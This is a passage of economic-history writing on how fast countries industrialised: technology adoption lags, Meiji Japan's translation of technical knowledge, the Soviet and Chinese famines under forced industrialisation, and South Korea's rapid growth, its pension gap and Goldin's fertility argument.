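| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
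| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The delay in adopting new technologies shrank faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used them widened. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri attribute about three-quarters of this divergence to technology. In their model, late adoption matters most in the nineteenth century and less intensive use matters most in the twentieth.

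More recent data are partly encouraging. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the study to 31 technologies and found an average lag of only two years for 4G mobile networks. Their estimate that developing countries use 4G 35 per cent more intensively than advanced ones is based on how many people live within range of a signal, not on how much they use it. Newer technologies don't always spread quickly. The silicon solar cell, which dates from 1954, had an average lag of 56 years.

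A shorter adoption lag doesn't mean that a country's economy changes proportionally faster, because most of the gains and the displacement come with intensive use.

### Why latecomers could grow faster

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers had an advantage because they could install in a few years what the leading country had built up over decades, while the leader had to wait for the next invention. He expected the most backward countries to grow fastest once they started, with larger factories and more help from institutions that made up for missing savings and entrepreneurs. These were mainly investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. Juhász and Steinwender write in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* that nineteenth-century governments tried a vast range of policies to promote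 industry, but that few studies have tested whether the policies worked.

Countries that started later have generally doubled their incomes in fewer years, a pattern that Parente and Prescott (2003) set out to explain. At Britain's growth rate in the first half of the nineteenth century, income per head would have taken 94 years to double. In Japan it grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1885 and 1900, and at that rate it would double in 50 years. In Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan it grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1995, fast enough to double in 12 years.

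It is fairer to compare countries from the same starting income. By Angus Maddison's estimates, British income per head took about fifty years to rise from $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 prices, beginning around 1840, while South Korea's took about ten, beginning around 1970.

The widening income gap since 1820 suggests that most countries did not manage to use this advantage, at least for a long time. Parente and Prescott blamed rules and interests that restricted people's choice of technology, and did not think that late starters had access to less knowledge. Japan's experience suggests that access to knowledge mattered more than they thought.

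### Japan's reforms after 1868

American warships forced Japan to end more than two centuries of near isolation in 1854, and trade with the West opened in 1858. In 1868 a group of samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, overthrew the shogunate that had ruled since the 1600s and governed in the name of the Emperor Meiji. They had reason to hurry because they feared being colonised. In an oath that April, the emperor promised to seek knowledge "throughout the world", and the new government did so.

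In December 1871 about half of the Japanese government's senior figures left on a tour of the United States and Europe that lasted until September 1873. The nobleman Iwakura Tomomi led the group, which visited factories, parliaments, schools and prisons. Meanwhile, the ministries hired hundreds of foreign engineers, teachers and advisers at high salaries. British engineers supervised the first railway, from Tokyo to Yokohama, and the Scottish engineer Henry Dyer ran a new engineering college from 1873. The government treated these foreigners as temporary and sent students abroad to learn how to replace them.

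It changed other institutions just as quickly:

- In 1871 it abolished the feudal domains and put prefectures under central control in their place.
- In 1872 it announced compulsory primary schooling for boys and girls.
- In 1873 it replaced the old taxes on harvests with a tax of 3 per cent of the value of land, payable in money, which gave it a predictable income.
- It drew on French and German models for new legal codes, and on German ones for the constitution of 1889.

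Most of Japan's major reforms were in place by 1875, but income per head grew by only 0.6 per cent a year between 1870 and 1885. Manufactures made up about a quarter of exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend. Their share then rose steadily to about 60 per cent by 1896, the largest increase that Juhász and colleagues found in any country between 1880 and 1910. Tariffs can't explain the change, because treaties with the Western powers kept Japan's import duties at around 5 per cent until the end of the 1890s.

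### The first silk and cotton mills

Silk reeling is one example of how Japan adapted foreign methods. In 1872 the government opened a large mill at Tomioka as a model for others, with French machinery and a French manager, Paul Brunat. It usually lost money. Private reelers in Nagano copied the parts that affected thread quality and built the rest cheaply from wood and pottery instead of metal. Japanese producers already knew a great deal about silk, so these owners could judge what was safe to leave out.

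Cotton took longer. The lord of Satsuma was already interested in machine spinning when he showed his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu an English book. Ishikawa could read Dutch but not English, so translators in Nagasaki spent a year putting the book into Dutch. It turned out to be about cotton spinning, and the lord decided to build a mill. Ishikawa's mill at Kagoshima, the first in Japan, began work in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired him. Around 1880 the government sponsored a series of small, mostly water-driven mills with 2,000 spindles each, but they did badly.

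The Osaka Spinning Company succeeded in 1883 with more than 10,000 spindles, steam power and an engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, who had studied in London and worked in a Lancashire mill. It ran its machines day and night. Other companies copied it, and by 1897 Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported. By 1910, according to Gregory Clark's figures, which Juhász and colleagues quote, Japanese spinning mills produced 96 per cent as much as British ones for each unit of capital, while Chinese mills produced 79 per cent as much. The measure leaves out labour, and Japanese mills employed many more workers for each machine.

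### Putting technical knowledge into Japanese

Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein think Japanese industry grew suddenly because Japanese people could suddenly read about industrial techniques. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

Japanese had no words for most of the new machines, so translators first had to create them, and each might invent a different one. The shogunate had set up an Institute of Barbarian Books in the 1850s to deal with this. The institute published only 200 copies of an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862 and reprinted it more widely in 1866, and a much larger dictionary followed in the early 1870s. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers knew, so the telegraph became *denshin*,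 or "electric message". The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

The stock of technical books in Japanese doubled every 44 years between 1600 and 1860, and every eight years between 1870 and 1900. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books. At least 74 per cent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a translation that a rival could paraphrase.

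The timing alone proves little, because publishers might print more technical books when industry is already growing. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared industries by measuring how closely the wording of each industry's English-language manuals matched the descriptions in British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals matched closely and charcoal manuals hardly at all, so textile makers had more to gain from reading about British inventions. This measure doesn't depend on what anyone chose to translate.

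They then examined exports from 1880 to 1910. In Japan, if an industry's manuals were one standard deviation closer to the patents, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. This effect appeared only after 1890. Regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian showed a similar but smaller effect. Other poor regions, which had few technical books in their own languages, showed none on average.

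This comparison makes several rival explanations less likely. Japan's currency was tied to silver, which was losing value against gold. This made its exports cheaper, but it did so for charcoal as well as cotton. Railways and banks were also common in countries that did not industrialise. Still, the share of manufactures in exports began rising in 1884, some years before the pattern across industries appeared, so something else probably started the rise. Schooling also improved over the same years, and people had to be able to read to use the translated books. Juhász and colleagues call translated knowledge necessary but not sufficient, and even "necessary" is a strong claim when Japan is the only poor country in the evidence that translated on this scale.

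The results count against the idea that all countries had the same access to knowledge. A manual in a London library was of little use to a mill owner in Osaka until someone translated it. But Parente and Prescott's emphasis on social choices still applies, in a different form, because paying for translation was a choice that few governments made.

### Who paid for the speed

The Japanese government ended the livelihood of the samurai, who with their families made up about one-twentieth of the population. Their hereditary stipends took roughly a third of government revenue. The government began by taxing the stipends and offering to buy them out, and in 1876 it forced all the remaining holders to accept bonds instead. For most of them, the interest was much less than the stipend had been, and inflation soon reduced its value further. Some became officials, teachers, policemen or businessmen,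 but many others fell into poverty. Unlike British weavers, the samurai received some compensation, but their whole class lost its position within a decade.

Samurai rebelled in Saga in 1874 and in several other places in 1876. The largest revolt began in Satsuma in February 1877 under Saigō Takamori, who had helped to found the regime. The new conscript army did not defeat it until September, and well over 10,000 people died. Farmers had also rioted over the land tax, which the government cut to 2.5 per cent in 1877. The government printed money to pay for the war, which caused inflation. When it cut spending severely from 1881 to stop the inflation, the price of rice roughly halved. The land tax was a fixed sum of money, so many farmers could no longer pay it and lost their land.

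Their daughters did much of the work in the new mills. Recruiters paid a girl's father an advance, and she worked to pay it off, often living in a dormitory that she could not leave freely. Cotton mills ran two shifts of about twelve hours, and silk reelers often worked longer. Tuberculosis spread easily in the crowded dormitories, and sick women carried it home to their villages. Officials documented much of this in a detailed 1903 report. Still, these wages were the best available to some poor families. The women also had some power to resist, and many ran away.

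Japan did not pass a national factory law until 1911, and the law did not take effect until 1916. It set a minimum age of 12 and limited women and children under 15 to twelve hours a day in factories with 15 or more workers. Owners of spinning mills won a long exemption for night work, which women continued to do until 1929. The first limits applied 33 years after the Osaka mill opened, and night work ended after 46 years. Britain took longer to reach its Factory Act of 1833, which came 62 years after its first powered cotton mill. But ignorance can explain very little of Japan's delay, because Japanese officials could have read decades of British factory inspectors' reports before the Osaka mill opened. They had considered a law since the 1880s, and employers had opposed it.

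### What Japan could copy and what it had to learn

Japan was quickest to copy the things that a government could order or buy. It had a telegraph line within two years of the Restoration, a railway within four and a national land tax within five. It could also import a complete cotton mill, although the failures before 1883 show that the machines alone were not enough.

Skills took longer to develop. In 1873 little more than a quarter of Japanese children attended primary school, and attendance did not pass 90 per cent until the early 1900s. The large spinning companies set up their own schools for male workers, with textbooks based mainly on the catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, the Lancashire firm that supplied many of their machines. Japanese firms did not make spinning machinery that could compete with British products until after the First World War.

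The wider economy changed more slowly still. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan adopted later nineteenth-century inventions about as soon as other industrial countries did, and many twentieth-century inventions sooner. Yet its income per head rose only from 42 per cent of the average for today's OECD countries in 1870 to 56 per cent in 1920. It caught up with Britain's around 1980.

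## Forced industrialisation in the Soviet Union and China, 1928–1962

Japan needed about a century to catch up with Britain's income. The Soviet government after 1928 and the Chinese government after 1958 tried to make much of the same progress in a few years, and millions of people starved to death in each country. Both cases suggest that a rapid transformation does more harm than a slow one, but it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from speed, because these governments also took grain by force and punished people who said that the plans were failing.

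### Grain and labour for the first five-year plan

After revolution and civil war, Russian output per head in 1921 was 63 per cent below its 1913 level, according to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*. It recovered most of the loss under the New Economic Policy (NEP), which let peasants farm for themselves and sell their grain. In 1928, 87 per cent of the workforce was still in agriculture, but it produced only 48 per cent of GDP. If everyone who moved to industry became as productive as the people already there, moving a tenth of the workforce would have raised GDP by about a third:

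10 × (0.52 / 0.13) − 10 × (0.48 / 0.87) ≈ 34 per cent

The new workers would need machines and food, and Stalin wanted to provide both quickly. In 1931 he told factory managers that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up before its enemies crushed it. But the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, put investment into steel and machinery, so peasants had little to buy with the money they earned from selling grain.

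Collective farming was supposed to provide money and workers for industry. Officials merged peasant holdings into large farms, which had to deliver fixed quotas of grain at low prices. The state sold food in the towns for much more, spent the difference on industry, and exported some of the grain to buy foreign machinery. Planners also expected large farms with tractors to need fewer workers, freeing the rest for factories. Bernstein writes in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* that delivering the quota, whatever the conditions, was the "first commandment" for rural officials.

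The share of peasant households in collective farms rose from about 4 per cent in mid-1929 to more than half by March 1930. During the 1930s the state deported about 2.3 million people as kulaks, or supposedly rich peasants. Many other peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them up. The country lost about half its horses within five years, well before it had enough tractors to replace them.

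### Output, towns and consumption

Soviet industry grew very fast. Between 1928 and 1940, pig iron output multiplied by 4.5, electricity by 9 and machine tools by 20, according to *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012). The paper estimates that GDP per head rose by 80 per cent, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate it would double in 14 years, compared with 94 in early nineteenth-century Britain. Robert Allen's estimate is lower, with total GDP rising by 72 per cent between 1928 and 1939, before adjusting for population growth. The urban population grew from about 26 million in the 1926 census to 56 million in 1939.

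Historians disagree more about consumption. In the early 1960s Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman found that consumption per head fell and did not return to its 1928 level until around 1950. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen estimates that it rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. He agrees that real wages fell in most urban jobs, but average consumption could still rise because millions of people moved from villages to towns, where even a reduced wage bought more than they had before.

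Allen also calculates that the food supply rose from 2,500 calories per person a day in the late 1920s to 2,900 in the late 1930s. R. W. Davies and his co-authors object that he overestimated how much of the harvest was left for food. Soviet household surveys, which recorded food consumption directly, show a slight fall in calories over the interwar years. The surveys are probably better evidence on food, but they don't rule out gains in other goods for people who had moved to the towns.

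These averages leave out the worst years. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Ukraine had the most deaths, while Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. By Allen's figures, the Soviet Union had 2,022 calories per person per day in 1932, almost the same as in 1929, when there was no famine. If he is right, the famine resulted from how the state distributed food. In January 1933, the state also barred peasants in Ukraine and part of the North Caucasus from leaving to look for food.

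### Whether growth required collective farms

In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Allen argued that central planning was an effective way to industrialise, but that collective farming added little. He used a model with about fifty equations to simulate the Soviet economy from 1928 to 1939 under different policies. He varied the share of new machinery and materials that went back into heavy industry, which was 7 per cent in the 1920s and 23 per cent in the mid-1930s. He also tested the effect of the soft budget constraint, under which factories had to meet output targets and the state covered their losses. This led factories to hire people whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away. The index numbers below are calculated from Allen's results.

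| Policies in the simulation | GDP in 1939 (1928 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Private farming, profit-seeking factories, 7% reinvested in heavy industry | 119.8 |
| The same, with 23% reinvested | 144.5 |
| The same, with soft budget constraints | 173.4 |
| The same, with collective farms instead of private ones | 181.5 |
| Actual result | 171.7 |

In Allen's model, collective farming adds about 5 per cent to GDP because it drove people into the towns faster. That gain is no larger than the model's error, since the version with collective farms overshoots the actual result by slightly more than 5 per cent. Allen also finds that collective farming reduced consumption per head.

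Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski took a less favourable view of Soviet planning than Allen did in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017). Allen had set some important quantities himself, such as how easily people moved to towns. Cheremukhin and his co-authors instead used a model that derives these quantities from market conditions and "wedges", which measure obstacles such as monopoly or the difficulty of leaving a village. They estimated the wedges for Tsarist Russia from 1885 to 1913, then projected that economy to 1940 as if the revolution had not happened.

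In Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev said that the Soviet economy had only slightly outperformed a projection of the Tsarist trend. It moved labour into industry very effectively, but productivity fell below that trend, by 10 per cent in agriculture and 7 per cent in manufacturing. If Tsarist Russia had removed monopolies and barriers to new firms, GDP per head in 1940 would have been about 50 per cent higher than it actually was. In the model, Russia would also have done much better with Japan's interwar policies.

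The Tsarist projection is the weakest part of this argument. Allen points out that the high wheat prices that had supported Russian growth before 1913 collapsed between the wars. Korolev separately predicts Russia's path from those of other countries and generally puts it below the actual Soviet level in the 1930s, though the result is sensitive to the method.

The two sides agree, however, that continuing the NEP would probably have been better than collectivisation. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheremukhin and colleagues found that the result for GDP depends on productivity growth. If productivity grows by 0.5 per cent a year, the Soviet economy overtakes the NEP economy by the end of the 1930s, though people would still have been better off under the NEP. If it grows by 2 per cent, Japan's rate at the time, the NEP economy is far ahead throughout. Even Allen's model, which is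 more favourable to Stalin, gives almost the same growth without collective farms. So it is difficult to defend the famine as necessary for rapid industrialisation.

### The Great Leap Forward

China adopted the Soviet strategy in the 1950s and then tried to speed it up. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that on 1 January 1958 the *People's Daily* called for the country to catch up with Britain in fifteen years and the United States in twenty to thirty. Steel was the main measure of success, and by the summer Mao Zedong expected to pass Britain in steel production within two or three years. Villagers built small furnaces to make steel and produced a lot of unusable metal.

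The Chinese government sent more than 100 million peasants to build irrigation works and reclaim land in the winter of 1957–58. In 1958 it recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, about twice the number who had worked in industry the year before. It raised investment from 24.9 per cent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 per cent in 1959. Farming families now belonged to large communes, ate in communal kitchens and could not legally store grain at home.

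China's leaders thought farms could spare the labour because they expected collective farming to raise yields enormously. Local officials then competed to report harvests that would confirm this. *China's Great Leap Forward*, published by the Association for Asian Studies, attributes widespread fraud and intimidation to unrealistic goals. Grain output actually fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and by another 16 per cent in 1960, while the state's share of the harvest rose by more than half between 1957 and 1959.

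Estimates of deaths in China's famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and 30 million is often cited. The government blamed the weather, which did make the harvests worse. But Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to government policy. Their 2001 draft with An put the share at more than 80 per cent, so it remains uncertain.

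### Why productive regions starved

As in the Soviet Union, the Chinese countryside as a whole seems to have had enough food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) calculates that rural areas kept about 2,329 calories per person a day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. It estimates that 1,871 would have been enough for heavy work and healthy children, and 804 to prevent mass deaths. The estimate of 804 looks too low, but rural areas also had more than 1,871.

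Food was badly distributed between regions. In normal years, death rates were no higher in regions that grew more grain per head, but during the famine they were. Meng and her co-authors attribute this to how the state set its quotas. It estimated each region's harvest in advance from past production and set the quota at what would remain after leaving people enough to eat and work. It collected that amount even if the harvest was smaller than estimated.

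An invented example shows why this hurts productive regions most. Suppose the state wants to leave 250 kg of grain per person. It expects harvests of 400 kg per person in one region and 280 kg in another, so it sets quotas of 150 kg and 30 kg. Both harvests then fall 15 per cent short.

| | Productive region, kg per person | Poorer region, kg per person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 280 |
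| Quota | 150 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 238 |
| Left with the fixed quota | 190 | 208 |
| Left if the quota also falls by 15% | 212.5 | 212.5 |

Officials had falsified many production figures, so Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, soil and other data that nobody had a reason to manipulate. They also checked the pattern across counties, using the number of people from each birth year who were still alive in 1990. They conclude from a rough calculation that inflexible quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. Other causes, including the zeal of provincial leaders, would account for the rest.

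### Speed, coercion and the suppression of bad news

There is strong evidence that coercion was a cause of the famines. Neither state let peasants keep their own grain, and both restricted their movement when the grain ran out. In China, it helped people survive until the next harvest when the government let families cook at home and plant sweet potatoes for themselves, and sometimes ignored black-market trade. Russia also had a massive famine in 1921–22, after years of war and forced grain collection but without any drive to industrialise.

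Leaders also made it dangerous to report failure. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views, and that autumn the state took too much grain from the villages. The state did not respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. The Soviet government denied its famine, and when the 1937 census found fewer people than it expected, it suppressed the results and arrested some of the statisticians. Honest reports would not have removed all the delay, though, because China's administration was also weak and communication was slow.

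The effect of speed is harder to isolate. China kept collective farms until the late 1970s and its quota system stayed largely the same, but it had no more famines after 1961. The state had stopped its most extreme policies and took a smaller share of the harvest, which never again fell as sharply as in 1959. This suggests that coercion was much deadlier when the government was in a hurry, but haste was not the only thing that changed, since the government had also learned from the disaster.

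The Soviet Union and China were both dictatorships, and China copied the Soviet Union, so their experience can't show how fast change affects people who are free to move, trade and complain. Nor does it show that fast growth itself causes famine. Income per head later grew faster in South Korea and Taiwan than it had in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, without causing a famine in either country.

### How haste made the errors larger

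The two cases show how haste can make a mistake larger before anyone corrects it. Farming gives a clear result only once a year. The Chinese government moved 16.4 million workers off the farms in 1958 before seeing how much could be harvested without them. If it had spread the move evenly over ten years, the first bad harvest would have come while most of the workers were still on the farms. A government that punished honest officials might have ignored that harvest too, but the mistake would have been much smaller.

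The food shortage in China also reduced later output. Stores from the 1959 harvest ran out early in 1960, months before the next harvest. Hungry people ate seed grain and unripe crops, and many were too weak to work properly. The government sent recent migrants back to their villages, but output still fell again that year. Soviet officials had likewise slowed collectivisation in the spring of 1930, but this could not restore the horses that peasants had slaughtered.

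Britain's factory laws also failed repeatedly, but Parliament could revise them while the mills kept running. Mao's government had changed farming, food storage and meals across most of the countryside within months, so few villages could fall back on their old arrangements. But the government did have grain. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts to the countryside, and it used up reserves of about 30 million tonnes. At least some of that grain was probably in store in the spring of 1960, when the death rate was highest.

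## South Korea: an industrial revolution within one lifetime

South Korea is a better test of what rapid industrialization does to people than Stalin's Russia or Mao's China. It was a dictatorship for much of its boom, but people could change jobs, move to the city and own land.

### From 1945 to the present

A person born in 1945, the year Japanese colonial rule ended, reached school age during the Korean War. The table shows how the country changed over the rest of that person's life. The income figures, in constant prices, and the urban shares for 1960 and 1980 come from *Babies and the Macroeconomy* (Goldin, 2024). The other figures come from official statistics and standard international estimates, and the schooling figures are rough.

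| Year | Age | Income per head, $ | Farm share of jobs, % | Urban share of population, % | Adults' average schooling, years | Life expectancy at birth, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 15 | 1,400 (late 1950s) | 63 (in 1963) | 28 | 4 | 55 |
| 1980 | 35 | 6,000 | 34 | 57 | 8 | 66 |
| 2005 | 60 | 27,000 | 8 | 81 | 11 | 78 |
| 2020 | 75 | – | 5 | 81 | 12 | 84 |

South Korea's income per head rose about 19-fold in less than fifty years, compared with a little over twofold in Britain between 1700 and 1870. *Boosting Productivity to Sustain Economic Growth in South Korea* (2025) puts Korean income per head at 11 per cent of the American level in 1970 and nearly three-quarters by 2020, when it was higher than Japan's.

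| Change | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Farm share of jobs falls from 32 to 24% | 4 years (1982–1986) | 40 years (1801–1841) |
| Urban share rises from about a third to just over half | about 13 years, to the late 1970s | 50 years (1801–1851, England and Wales) |
| Life expectancy rises from 55 to 78 | 45 years (1960–2005) | about 90 years, to the early 2000s |

According to K-Developedia, an online archive on Korean development, Korea's mix of jobs in the early 1960s resembled Britain's in 1700, and by 1990 it resembled Britain's in 1890. These comparisons are approximate because countries define towns differently, and Korea could import vaccines and antibiotics that nineteenth-century Britain did not have.

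Farming's share of jobs fell quickly, but the number of farm workers did not start to fall until the late 1970s. Factories recruited mostly young people from a growing population, and official unemployment fell from about 8 per cent in 1963 to 4 per cent or less by the late 1970s. In Polanyi's terms, adjustment kept up with change, at least for the young.

### Export targets and cheap credit

General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and ruled until his intelligence chief shot him in 1979. His government took control of the banks and set export targets for industries and large firms. Park reviewed the results with officials and businessmen at monthly meetings. Exporters could borrow at far lower interest rates than other firms and import materials duty-free. Firms that did badly risked losing their credit. Exports grew from about $120 million in 1964 to $10 billion in 1977.

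Export figures were much harder to fake than the harvest figures of the Great Leap Forward, since a foreign customer had to pay for the goods. Officials could see within months whether a plan was working. Some firms still sold abroad at a loss to keep their cheap loans.

Like Japan before it, Korea bought most of its technology from abroad. Japanese money and engineers helped build the state steelworks at Pohang, which began production in 1973. Hyundai had never built a large ship when it started a yard at Ulsan in 1972. It used Scottish designs, sent its people to Scotland for training, and launched its first supertankers in 1974.

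Workers could learn these methods quickly partly because mass schooling had come first. Only about a fifth of Korean adults could read in 1945, but nearly all children attended primary school by 1960, when the country was still very poor. Land reform had also turned many tenants into owners, who could afford to keep their children in school longer.

Haste caused mistakes. From 1973 the government directed credit to steel, ships, machinery and chemicals, and by 1979 Korea had more heavy industry than it could use, high inflation and large foreign debts. Output fell in 1980, but the government could merge firms and cut lending, and growth resumed the next year. Economists still disagree about how much the government's directed lending added to growth. Schooling, high investment and an open American market might have produced much of that growth anyway.

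### Dictatorship, democracy and social insurance

Korea copied labour laws from abroad before it had much industry. Its Labour Standards Act of 1953 set an eight-hour day, but officials rarely enforced it. In November 1970 Jeon Tae-il, a 22-year-old garment worker in Seoul, burned himself to death in protest. Park gave himself almost unlimited powers in 1972. In May 1980 soldiers under his successor, Chun Doo-hwan, killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju, and many estimates are higher.

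In June 1987 mass protests forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections. Workers held more than 3,000 strikes over the next three months, and union membership nearly doubled by 1989. Income per head kept growing at about the old rate for another nine years, so fast growth could continue without a dictatorship. It's harder to say whether an elected government could have started it.

| Institution | First law | First effective step | Wide coverage | Age then of someone born in 1945 |
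|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 1963, voluntary | 1977: firms with 500 or more workers | 1989 | 44 |
| Pensions | 1973, shelved | 1988: firms with 10 or more workers | 1999 | 54 |
| Unemployment insurance | 1993 | 1995: firms with 30 or more workers | 1998 | 53 |
| Union rights | 1953, restricted from 1961 | 1987: fewer barriers to forming a union | 1999: a second national federation and a teachers' union become legal | 54 |

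These institutions took between 26 and 36 years from the start of the boom in 1963 to cover most people. The comparable British reforms took longer, but Korea's economy changed far more in the meantime. At 6 per cent growth a year, income per head rises about eightfold in 36 years, whereas British income per head rose by about 40 per cent in the 52 years Britain took to limit child labour effectively.

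Ignorance can't explain much of the delay. Park's government passed a pension law in 1973 and shelved it when oil prices rose. Universal health insurance and a working pension scheme both arrived within two years of the 1987 protests, though the regime had already planned some of these changes.

During the Asian financial crisis, unemployment rose from under 3 per cent in 1997 to about 7 per cent in 1998. The government extended unemployment insurance to almost all firms in October 1998, but most people already out of work could not claim because they had not paid in.

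### Too early for a pension

A pension scheme based on contributions takes a working life to mature. Korea's scheme bases its target pension on forty years of contributions, which stop at 60. Someone born in 1945 was 43 when the scheme opened, so they could pay in for at most 17 years as an employee of a large firm, about ten as a farmer and about six as a Seoul shopkeeper. Many women paid nothing because employers had expected them to leave when they married.

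This generation had expected to rely on its children. Hwang, Yang and colleagues, writing for the OECD, note that children provided their parents' old-age security until a few decades ago. In the government's social survey, the share of Koreans who said families should support elderly parents fell from about 90 per cent in 1998 to about 27 per cent in 2018. People who had supported their own parents and paid for their children's education found that the obligation had weakened by the time they needed support themselves.

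In the OECD's latest comparison (2025), 40 per cent of Koreans over 65 are poor, meaning their income is below half the national median. This is the highest rate in the OECD, although it has fallen from 48 per cent in 2011. The poverty rate for the whole population was 14.9 per cent in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Elderly Relative Poverty Rate at 40%... Highest Among OECD Countries*. Koreans aged 66 to 75 have 76 per cent of the average income, while those over 75, who had even less time to build a pension, have 57 per cent. Among Koreans aged 65 to 69, 57 per cent still work, compared with 26 per cent across the OECD.

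The national rate is falling largely because people born between 1955 and 1963 are retiring with better pensions, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. An April 2025 reform raised contributions from 9 to 13 per cent of pay and slightly increased future pensions, but it does little for someone who is already 80.

These figures overstate hardship in one respect because they count income but, as OECD's *Old-age income poverty* cautions, leave out housing and other wealth. The poverty line has also risen with everyone else's income, so a poor 80-year-old today probably has more to live on than an average family did in 1960.

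Rapid growth helped to create this gap, because it meant that more people reached old age with savings and pension rights from a much poorer economy. But the government could have paid the elderly more from taxes. It introduced a small tax-funded pension in 2008 and doubled it in 2014. Japan also grew very fast after the war, but it extended pensions to the whole population in 1961, before most of its boom, and its old-age poverty rate is 20 per cent or a little more. Much of the Korean difference is therefore a result of policy.

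### Testing "compressed modernity"

The sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup of Seoul National University calls Korea's experience "compressed modernity", meaning that economic, political and cultural changes came so close together that old and new ways of life had to coexist, often within one family. In *South Korea under Compressed Modernity*, he treats the family as the basis of the process. Families paid for education, looked after the old and supported relatives who moved to the city, which let the state and the big firms spend their money on growth. The Korea Society's *Korea's Compressed Modernity and Its Risks* quotes his view that these strategies had "existentially hazardous consequences in virtually all areas of public and private life".

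If Chang is right about families, the worst strains should appear where the state left the most to them. Korea broadly fits this. Old-age support and the cost of raising children became serious problems, while health improved enormously under compulsory insurance. The word "compressed" is less helpful for explaining the strains, because Chang attributes them to choices a fast-growing country could have made differently.

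The claim about "virtually all areas" is too broad, because life expectancy rose by almost thirty years and Korea became a stable democracy. A theory that attributes both the successes and the failures to compression is hard to disprove, so it works better as a description of Korea than as a prediction about other countries.

### Goldin on growth, housework and babies

Claudia Goldin, an economic historian who won the Nobel prize in 2023, makes a more testable argument about speed by comparing two groups of six countries. Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States grew fairly steadily through the twentieth century. Greece, Italy, Japan, Korea, Portugal and Spain stagnated until the 1950s or 1960s and then grew very fast. The steady growers reached a fertility rate of about two children per woman in the 1970s and stayed near it until around 2010. In the fast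 growers, fertility dropped below two by the mid-1980s and to about 1.3 by the late 1990s.

Goldin argues that beliefs about men's and women's roles changed more slowly than incomes did. Her example is a Korean boy born around 1980. His parents had grown up in the 1960s and probably moved from a village to Seoul. They expected him to be in charge of his household and his wife to do the housework. By the time he married, around 2005, income per head had grown 4.5-fold and women his age had different plans. Between 1995 and 2005, the share of women aged 25 to 34 with some higher education rose from 24 to 51 per cent, and employment among women aged 25 to 29 rose from 48 to 68 per cent.

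Goldin's model expresses this as a disagreement about how many children to have. Each person's preferred number is

F = P^α × C^(1−α)

where *P* is the norm inherited from the parents' generation, *C* is the number that suits current conditions, and α is the weight on the past. Men benefit more from tradition, so their α is larger. Both *P* and *C* are lower when income at the time is higher, by a factor of income^(−δ). Dividing the man's number by the woman's gives

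F(men) / F(women) = (income at 20 / income at birth)^(δ × (α(men) − α(women)))

If the exponent is 0.2, men want 35 per cent more children than women do when income has grown 4.5-fold. They want only 4 per cent more when it has grown by a fifth, about as much as it grew in Britain over 25 years in the early nineteenth century. The couple settles on a number between the husband's and the wife's preferred numbers, closer to the wife's if she does most of the housework and childcare.

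Goldin's equations explain disagreement between partners about family size better than they explain low fertility. For any given current income, faster growth means that the couple's parents were poorer, so both partners inherit a norm of larger families and want *more* children. Fertility can be lower in a fast-growing country only if housework is divided more unequally there. Goldin takes that inequality from each country's traditions, not from growth. Her argument about speed therefore depends on the plausible but untested assumption that men's habits at home would have changed more in a slower transition.

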